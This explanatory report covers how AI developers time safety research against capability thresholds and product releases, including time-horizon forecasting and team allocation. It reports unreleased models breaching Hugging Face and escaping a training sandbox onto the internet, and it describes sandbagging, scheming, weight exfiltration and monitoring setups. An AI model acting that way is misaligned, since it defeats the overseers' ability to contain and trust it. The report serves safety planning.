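# Timing AI safety research against capability thresholds and product releases

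## What is being scheduled, and against what?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train AI models and sell access to them. Each generation is more capable, and some of the new abilities are dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The developers want protective measures in place before a model can do such things, and those measures take time to invent, build and test. Timing AI safety research means deciding what to work on, and when to start, so that each measure works by the time it is needed. The companies have to do this while releasing products on a separate schedule.

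Developers began to publish rules for this in September 2023, when Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most are if-then rules that require a certain protection to be in place if a model reaches a certain ability. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published policies.

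### The basic terms

A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer says it needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In biology, for example, a model reaches High when it can meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological threat. Critical means a kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI first rated a model, Astra, as Critical in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

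A *safeguard* is a measure in operation that lowers the risk from a model, such as a classifier (an automated filter) that blocks requests for help with weapons. A *safety technique* is a method that comes out of research and may become a safeguard or a test. For example, reading signs of trouble from a model's internal activity is a technique, which becomes a safeguard when a detector uses it on live traffic and pages an engineer. A technique's *lead time* is the time from starting work on it to having it work reliably in production. If a team starts work on a classifier in January and first trusts it with live traffic in September, the lead time is eight months.

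*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, often before the public has access to it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's practices, says that OpenAI's employees can give a model access to resources including the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

A *release gate* is a check that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers and reports the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group recommends what to do next, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation.

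### Three moments at which safety work falls due

Safety work can be due before or during training, before internal deployment, or before public release, and a single threshold can create a deadline at each of these points. For example, OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity requires security controls during development and safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts on aims its developer did not intend, before large-scale internal deployment. Safeguards against malicious users are not due until external deployment. The Critical level requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

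OpenAI now organizes its whole process this way. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During training, OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, so it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment, the model's own tendency to behave as intended.

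OpenAI also wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so it is only partly right to conclude that containment has to be ready first and that alignment methods have longer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational.

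METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives the standard argument against leaving all of this until release. Testing before sale suits cars and children's toys, where the main risk falls on the customer. A powerful AI model can hurt people who never bought it, even from inside the laboratory. Thieves can steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and employees can secretly misuse it. The model can also act on unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, which METR pointed out could happen even during training.

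Training is also harder to undo than release. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it from public use, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if training stops. METR considered tests before release necessary, but wanted earlier ones added, before widespread internal use at the latest.

In January 2025 this was mostly argument, but by 2026 there were real cases. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, IT之家 reported, a research model still in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network configuration and got limited access to the internet. Neither model had been released to the public, so a check at release would have come too late.

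A company can also keep a model internal for a long time. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The release gate kept it from customers, but the weights still exist and need guarding. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the power of AI and human control of it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarizes Mills's reporting as saying that both companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. Accounts from unnamed insiders deserve some caution, but an Anthropic spokesperson conceded the basic point that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*).

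The industry's written policies reflect this unevenly. Of the twelve policies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. They usually call for testing during training, before deployment and after deployment, with no separate testing point for internal use.

### Four kinds of safety work

Safety work also differs in what sets its deadline. For some of it, the deadline is a particular release. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers several months to look for failures in snapshots of the model from different stages of training. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* records that the testers spoke 45 languages between them. Work like this gets more time if the launch is delayed and less if it is moved up.

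Reports can be tied to releases too. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. These reports assess the danger that a model might work against its developer. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the running log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026).

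Other safeguards are tied to a threshold, so that the deadline is an event with no date attached. In October 2024 Anthropic described the protections it was building for ASL-3, a level of safeguards that its policy requires once a model can, for example, significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make weapons of mass destruction. The plan against misuse had four layers:

- access controls, with vetting for partners who need looser settings
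- classifiers that score prompts and answers in real time, while the model is still writing
- slower monitoring after the fact, in which a cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one
- detection of new jailbreaks (tricks that get past the other protections), followed by rapid retraining of the classifiers

Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding and gave no completion date, but the rule that the safeguards must exist when a model crosses the threshold was binding. A developer in this position has to start work on safeguards before it is sure they are needed. OpenAI's framework commits the company to start once a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even before anyone has formally decided that it has.

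Security and monitoring have to run all the time, so their deadline is the first moment there is something to watch. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face breach. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the gravest cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

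The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI had previously monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The missing coverage was in effect overdue, and OpenAI delayed its own research while adding it.

Exploratory research has no natural deadline. It includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and research on how people can oversee models more capable than themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training runs, for debugging and alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The findings may be very useful, but nothing in the arrangement, as ITPro describes it, requires OpenAI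 to wait for them before a launch.

OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories, which are abilities it cannot yet measure rigorously or that do harm mainly by weakening other protections. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a test than it would in real conditions. The company says it is investing in these areas now, but it sets no deadline for results.

Work can move from one kind to another. Detectors that read internal activity were a research topic before OpenAI ran them on every token. Oversight research may be heading the same way. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman have proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. To pass the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria that focus on whether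 people can still monitor the model. If the industry adopted that rule, oversight research would have a deadline, which it now lacks.

### Why the dates are hard to fix

In principle, the latest safe date to start work on a technique is the date it is needed minus its lead time. Suppose a threshold will arrive 6 to 18 months from now and a technique will take 8 to 14 months. The team can wait 10 months before starting in the best case, but should have started 8 months ago in the worst. If the technique is needed during training rather than at release, both dates move earlier by however long the model spends inside the company before release.

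The range for the threshold is wide because developers struggle to tell even whether a model has already crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it liked. Its earlier policy had called for a sixfold margin of scale in its tests, to give warning before a model reached a threshold. By October 2024 the company had acknowledged that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it had early evidence that Astra had reached that level.

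Research durations are no easier to estimate. For Critical capabilities, OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. Nobody can sensibly estimate how long it will take to develop safeguards that have not been specified. Business Today, citing Axios, reports that researchers at the two companies have not found reliable technical ways to control how the unreleased models behave in internal tests. OpenAI also finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow, so a finished technique may later become inadequate.

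Companies control their own release dates, but competition strongly influences them. Altman and Brockman want common standards partly so that a company that takes more precautions does not fall behind its rivals. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not tell whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety, though the state has yet to prove this.

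However, competition does not determine every date. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident.

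## How do planners estimate when a technique will be needed?

Planners work backwards from the date when they expect a model to reach a threshold. Besides the lead time, they subtract a margin in case either estimate is wrong:

latest start = expected date of the threshold − lead time − margin

If the threshold is 24 months away, the technique needs 18 months of work and the team wants 3 months of margin, the team can wait 3 months before starting. Much of the public work on estimating when thresholds will be reached starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete.

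### Time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form:

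P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure at METR, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days. Recent growth was faster, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In April 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Both new estimates fall between METR's long-run figure and its figure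 since 2024.

A planner therefore has to choose between estimates of roughly seven, four and three months. The estimates based on shorter periods use more recent data but fewer models. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023 and none for the period since 2024.

METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it used in mid-2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. The uncertainty is large even below 16 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

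### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and that a lab expects to need a new safeguard when the horizon reaches 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. The horizon would have to double log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, times. Multiplying that by the doubling time in months gives the number of months until the threshold.

| Doubling time | Threshold arrives in | A 12-month project finishes | An 18-month project finishes |
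|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 24 months | 12 months early | 6 months early |
| 4 months | about 14 months | 2 months early | 4 months late |
| 89 days | about 10 months | 2 months late | 8 months late |

An 18-month project that starts today would finish on time only at the slowest of the three rates. All three come from reasonable readings of the same kind of data, so the choice of window determines whether the project appears comfortably early or badly late.

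The planner doesn't know which rate will hold, so they next assign a probability to each possible arrival date. For illustration, the threshold has a 25% chance of arriving in month 10, a 50% chance of month 14 and a 25% chance of month 24. The 12-month project is late only if the threshold arrives in month 10, a 25% chance. The 18-month project is late if the threshold arrives in month 10 or 14, a 75% chance. Across all three cases, the 18-month project leaves the lab without protection for an average of four months.

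The median arrival date here, month 14, is a poor deadline. A team that schedules its work to finish in month 14 has a 25% chance of being late, and if the work slips by a month, that chance rises to 75%. With a smoother spread of dates, the threshold would arrive before the median date half the time. The average date, 15.5 months, is an even worse deadline because the slow case pulls it later.

How much earlier the team should aim depends on how much harm a delay would do. Suppose a month without the safeguard does nine times as much harm as a month in which a finished safeguard sits unused. The plan with the least average harm then aims for the date that has a 10% chance of being too late, because 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. In this example, that date is month 10. An 18-month project can't meet it even if work starts immediately, so the lab would have to find a faster substitute or delay the model.

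Lead times are uncertain too. If the project is equally likely to take 12 or 18 months, the chance of being late is 50%.

### Where the trend can mislead

The example assumed that 167 hours was the right target. Developers' thresholds usually describe what a model can do in the world, and someone has to translate that into a horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of their own method. They were forecasting when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, and they were unsure which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does.

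In April, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought this milestone required (at 80% reliability) from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the target to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by more than six months. That shift comes entirely from one person's changed judgment about the target, without any new measurement of the growth rate.

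The tasks also cover a narrower range of abilities than the thresholds. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at quite different levels, so a lab worried about biological weapons can't use the software trend alone to estimate when its models will reach a threshold.

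Research also takes judgment, which is harder to score. In November 2026 METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of the new tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' results useful. If a threshold depends on that kind of work, the time horizon on checkable tasks will make the threshold look closer than it is.

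Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical of fast timelines, uses internal company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 gives him some support, as the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A planner who starts the worked example from 3 hours instead of 16 has to add 2.4 doublings, or almost ten months at the four-month rate.

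The same figures are less reassuring about the speed of growth, however. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam reports slower growth at 80% reliability, and a safeguard may well be needed only when models are that reliable. But at lower success rates, his objection applies more to models' current abilities than to how fast they are improving.

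Two statistical re-analyses help show which parts of the METR trend planners can rely on. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. It found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months if horizons double every four months.

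Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the best models crossed most of this easy range after 2023. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore be an artifact of the scale, and it would be a mistake to count on quite the same pace for longer tasks.

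A technique could also be needed sooner than planners expect, because AI may be speeding up AI research. METR sent researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks to look for this effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main result, that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

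If that continues, a constant doubling time is the wrong assumption. If the first doubling in the worked example takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the threshold arrives in 12 months instead of 14, leaving no spare time in the 12-month project.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

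The result is also close to a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold for AI research is met when AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with the pace from 2018 to 2024. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above a doubling, but METR used a different baseline, so its figure can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

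### How far the forecasts diverge

The AI Futures Project's 2026 publications show how quickly an expected date can move. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which, if continued, would have put the same events between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, their preliminary figure for the pace was 75%.

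Within a week of METR publishing its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

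All of these forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as a system good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. Anthropic's safety roadmap assumes early 2027 for planning around automated research.

Even within that one update, calculations by the same people in the same week give dates well over a year apart. Their main model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Extrapolating from how much users say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

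Others who take the danger seriously are less sure of 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that timelines should shorten, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the consensus in that community is that extreme risks are a few years away, and notes that people outside it hotly contest many of the premises. Naam would put the date even later.

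These forecasts are for broad milestones, and models could reach a lab's thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons well before then. Still, the forecasts differ too much for a plan to rely on a single date. An 18-month project that starts in December 2026 finishes in June 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right and the work was meant to be ready for a superhuman researcher, it finishes at least six months late. If the mid-2028 extrapolation is right, it finishes barely in time, and on Naam's view there is no hurry.

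Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan has to work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027. For a lab, this probably means having a cruder safeguard, such as narrower access or closer monitoring, that it can switch on within weeks while the longer project continues. Labs also have some control over when safeguards are needed, because a company willing to hold back a model can add time at the end, when it knows more about how late its safeguards are.

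### Buying margin

No lab can forecast well when a technique will be needed, so developers have tried to make sure they get advance warning instead. The simplest way is to test models at fixed intervals, measured in months or in growth in training compute, so that a model can't be over a capability threshold for long without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's first policy set an interval of three months between rounds of testing. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late because its teams had wanted more time for elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. In response, it extended the interval to six months. The extension has some merit, because a rushed test makes a threshold look further away than it is, and some of the company's tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times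 and keeping the best answer.

How much the horizon grows between tests depends on how fast models are improving and how often they are tested. With a doubling time of seven months and tests three months apart, it grows by a factor of about 1.3. With a doubling time of four months and tests six months apart, it grows by a factor of 2.8. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so tests scheduled only by date could skip a model.

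A safety buffer deals with growth between tests by putting the alarm below the threshold. How far below depends on how long the safeguard will take, since the team may start only when the alarm goes off. In terms of time horizons:

buffer = 2^((testing interval + lead time) / doubling time)

If tests run every six months and a safeguard takes twelve months to prepare, the alarm has to be set low enough to allow for 18 months of progress before the threshold. If time horizons double every seven months, that requires a buffer of about sixfold, so the alarm for a 167-hour threshold belongs at 28 hours. If they double every four months, the buffer is about 23-fold and the alarm belongs at 7 hours. Neither alarm helps much in the worked example, because METR's mid-2026 tests could not reliably measure a 28-hour horizon, and a model with a 16-hour horizon has already passed 7 hours.

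The sixfold margin in Anthropic's early policy was a buffer of this kind, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). If effective compute grew tenfold a year, for example, the buffer would last a little over nine months. It was harder to know whether a test gave that much warning. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

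Google DeepMind's version of the idea is the early-warning evaluation, a test with an alert level set below the capability threshold. The alert is supposed to flag a model that may reach the threshold before the next round of tests. This is the right thing to predict, but setting the alert level requires estimating how much capabilities will grow between rounds, which Anthropic found it couldn't do with confidence.

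Current policies vary in how much of this they require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on the timing or frequency of tests in nine of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025. Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had none. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires modest foresight, because companies that sign it must define risk levels for each model, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. Since April, the trust that helps oversee the company has also been able to request outside review of those reports.

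The most cautious approach is to assume that the next model will cross the threshold, without waiting for a test result. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted this assumption in December 2025, while strengthening its models for defensive cybersecurity work and building several layers of protection. Anthropic reasoned similarly earlier that year when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

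Preparing safeguards for the next model release lets planners work to a date the company controls instead of one nobody knows. Some of those safeguards will turn out to have been unnecessary, or at least early. The approach also helps only with measures that a team can finish before that release. If a new model comes out every few months, work on a technique that takes 18 months to develop has to start several models ahead.

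## Should research start early or wait for better models?

The formula for the latest start date assumes that a technique takes the same time to develop whenever the team begins, which is often wrong. A team that starts now has more time but has to guess what future models will be like, while one that waits can study those models directly, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the research.

### Reasons to work now and reasons to wait

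In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave reasons both for starting early and for waiting. His main reason for waiting was what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who starts early may pick the wrong problem, solve one that mainstream AI research would have solved anyway, or struggle without tools that later make the work easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

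Other work is more valuable when done early. The sooner researchers learn that their field is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort they waste. Early training and better organisation bring benefits for longer. An hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord therefore recommended doing more of this groundwork over the next decade and more of the research on specific risks afterwards.

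Ord relied on a survey whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The decade he set aside for groundwork ended in 2024, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By Ord's reasoning, much of the direct work should now be under way.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) gave another reason to do direct work early. If a danger arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on it, and extra work makes more difference to a neglected problem. Ord accepted the point and added a note to his own essay that the effect could be large.

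Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of a little extra work today is proportional to:

p × n / r

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, r is the total work it will receive before anyone needs the solution, and n, which nearsightedness lowers, is how relevant today's work will turn out to be.

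He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. His colleagues' median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that early arrival would receive a tenth as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on later arrival.

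That calculation leaves out Ord's point that work today can attract more work tomorrow. When Cotton-Barratt assumed strong growth of this kind, the ratio fell to 0.66, which favours the later problem. His colleagues' estimates also varied so much that the first calculation gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every term and 153 with the highest. These results don't settle the question, but the formula helps identify what the answer depends on.

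Funders have the same choice, between spending now and saving for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, concluded that they should probably be spending more now. Saved money can also be lost, as it was at the FTX Foundation, one of the funders the paper named.

### Splitting a team between two dates

Suppose a lab has 12 safety researchers, and a dangerous capability will arrive either in one year (25% chance) or in three years (75%). Only a crude safeguard can be ready within one year, but the lab will need a thorough one if the capability arrives in three. How many people should work on the crude safeguard this year?

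Splitting the team by probability would put 3 people on the crude safeguard and 9 on the thorough one. But if the capability arrives late, the whole team can spend the next two years on the thorough safeguard, adding 24 researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt's formula, with n equal to 1 for both, gives the value of a little extra work on each:

| People on crude / thorough this year | Extra work on crude | Extra work on thorough |
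|---|---|---|
| 3 / 9 | 0.25 / 3 = 0.083 | 0.75 / 33 = 0.023 |
| 6 / 6 | 0.25 / 6 = 0.042 | 0.75 / 30 = 0.025 |
| 9 / 3 | 0.25 / 9 = 0.028 | 0.75 / 27 = 0.028 |

The best split is nine people preparing for the less likely date and three for the more likely one, and moving one more person would gain nothing. The less likely date gets more people because, if it proves right, the team will have only this year's work to rely on.

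If work on the thorough safeguard is worth half as much this year as later, because nobody has seen the models it has to protect, then all 12 people should work on the crude one. The result also depends on the two cases being equally harmful. If the late arrival would do three times as much damage, the best split with n = 1 is about 4 and 8.

Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence can't pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for the portfolio of work that people take on together. A lab can likewise divide its work among several possible dates, even if each researcher has to pick one to work towards.

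### Work that more people can't speed up

The example treats researcher-years as interchangeable, so that 12 people working for one year achieve as much as 4 people working for three. But some research is like building a skyscraper, in Ord's comparison, because each storey has to be finished before the next can begin. He calls this serial depth. Parallel work goes faster when more people share it.

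Suppose a technique needs 12 months of steps that must be done in order, plus 60 person-months of work that a team can divide up. Five people would finish in 24 months, 20 people in 15 months and 60 people in 13 months. In the earlier example, the threshold could arrive in month 10, 14 or 24. Five people starting today would finish just in time for month 24. Meeting month 14 would take 30 people, and no team could meet month 10 because the ordered steps alone take 12 months.

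Serial work therefore has to start first, even when the team knows little about the problem. If the thorough safeguard has three successive stages, each taking three people one year, then three people have to begin this year. The team's limited foresight would otherwise be a reason to assign them to the crude safeguard, but nobody can make up the lost year by hiring later.

Ord was less certain of this consideration than of any other, and noted that examples in the business literature spanned a couple of years at most. That is short compared with the decades he was planning for, but long for a lab that may reach a threshold in 10 to 24 months.

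### Plans for short timelines

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman set out what he thought a company like Anthropic would need to achieve. He led a safety research group there, but the list was his own opinion and didn't bind the company. He organised it by model capability, using Anthropic's safety levels. ASL-4 roughly covers AI with near-human autonomy, and ASL-5 covers broadly superhuman AI.

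| By the time models reach | What Bowman wanted in place |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 | Security that protects the weights from ordinary bad actors; monitoring of what models produce; strong tests for ASL-4 |
| ASL-4 | Training that makes models reliable research assistants; outside safeguards that hold even if a model tries to do harm; draft safety cases; security against all but the most sophisticated state attacks; strong tests for ASL-5 |
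| ASL-5 | A complete solution to the core problems of alignment, or to a related goal that rules out catastrophic loss of control; security against top-priority attacks by the most advanced states |

The tests come one level early because, in Bowman's experience, a good one takes many iterations, which is the kind of serial work Ord described. But most of the research for ASL-5 comes later, in a phase Bowman called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". He expected adequate safeguards for superhuman models to exist only if AI had already sped up safety research. His plan therefore deliberately leaves the hardest research until last and uses the time before it to make AI systems safe to use as researchers.

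In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) imagined a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and won't delay by more than three months. In his view, by the time an AI can replace a top researcher there, the company must have secured its model weights to at least SL4, the second-highest level on a published five-level scale. The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research also must not successfully *scheme*, which means secretly pursue its own goals.

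Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies scheming, but he wrote the plan in a personal capacity. He assumed no scientific breakthroughs before the deadline, so his top priorities were better versions of existing tools:

- keeping the model's written reasoning readable and honest, even at twice the running cost, or five times for high-stakes uses
- monitoring both the reasoning and the actions
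- control, meaning protections designed to work even if the model is scheming
- much better tests, and a better understanding of how scheming develops

He wanted basic research on interpretability and oversight to continue, but thought that relying on it was "too risky of a bet" with so little time. He also suggested that researchers might do better to write 100 project proposals for future AI systems to carry out than to run the experiments themselves.

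Hobbhahn's median forecast was that AI would reliably do eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks in 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed most research tasks of four to eight hours. Engineering and research tasks differ, but his timeline now looks somewhat fast.

The dates conflict most over security. Hobbhahn suspected that some protections take a few years to develop and won't seem urgent until it's too late, and he thought a lab probably couldn't meet every requirement of SL5, the strictest level, within two to three years. One reply to *The Checklist* argued that a lab needs SL5 as soon as AI makes its researchers more than five times as productive, earlier than Bowman had planned. If both are right, a lab on a short timeline would have to delay its models, because working harder wouldn't get SL5 ready in time. The same reply favoured spending perhaps five years or more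 with AI at the level of top human experts before building anything far more capable, whereas Hobbhahn's imaginary company allows three months.

A reader of Hobbhahn's plan pointed out that it assumes governments won't react in time, and so omits work on persuading and preparing them. This omission seems serious because governments could give every lab more time at once.

### Leaving the research to AI systems

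The best argument for waiting is that AI may soon make research much faster. If AI researchers arrive in a year and work ten times as fast as today's staff, a month of human work now will save them only about three days. In 2023, OpenAI built its Superalignment team around the hope of automating alignment research, and by 2026 Anthropic had begun to test the idea.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced failures such as political bias with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) then reported that AI agents did better than human researchers on the unsolved task of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Wen and colleagues say alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

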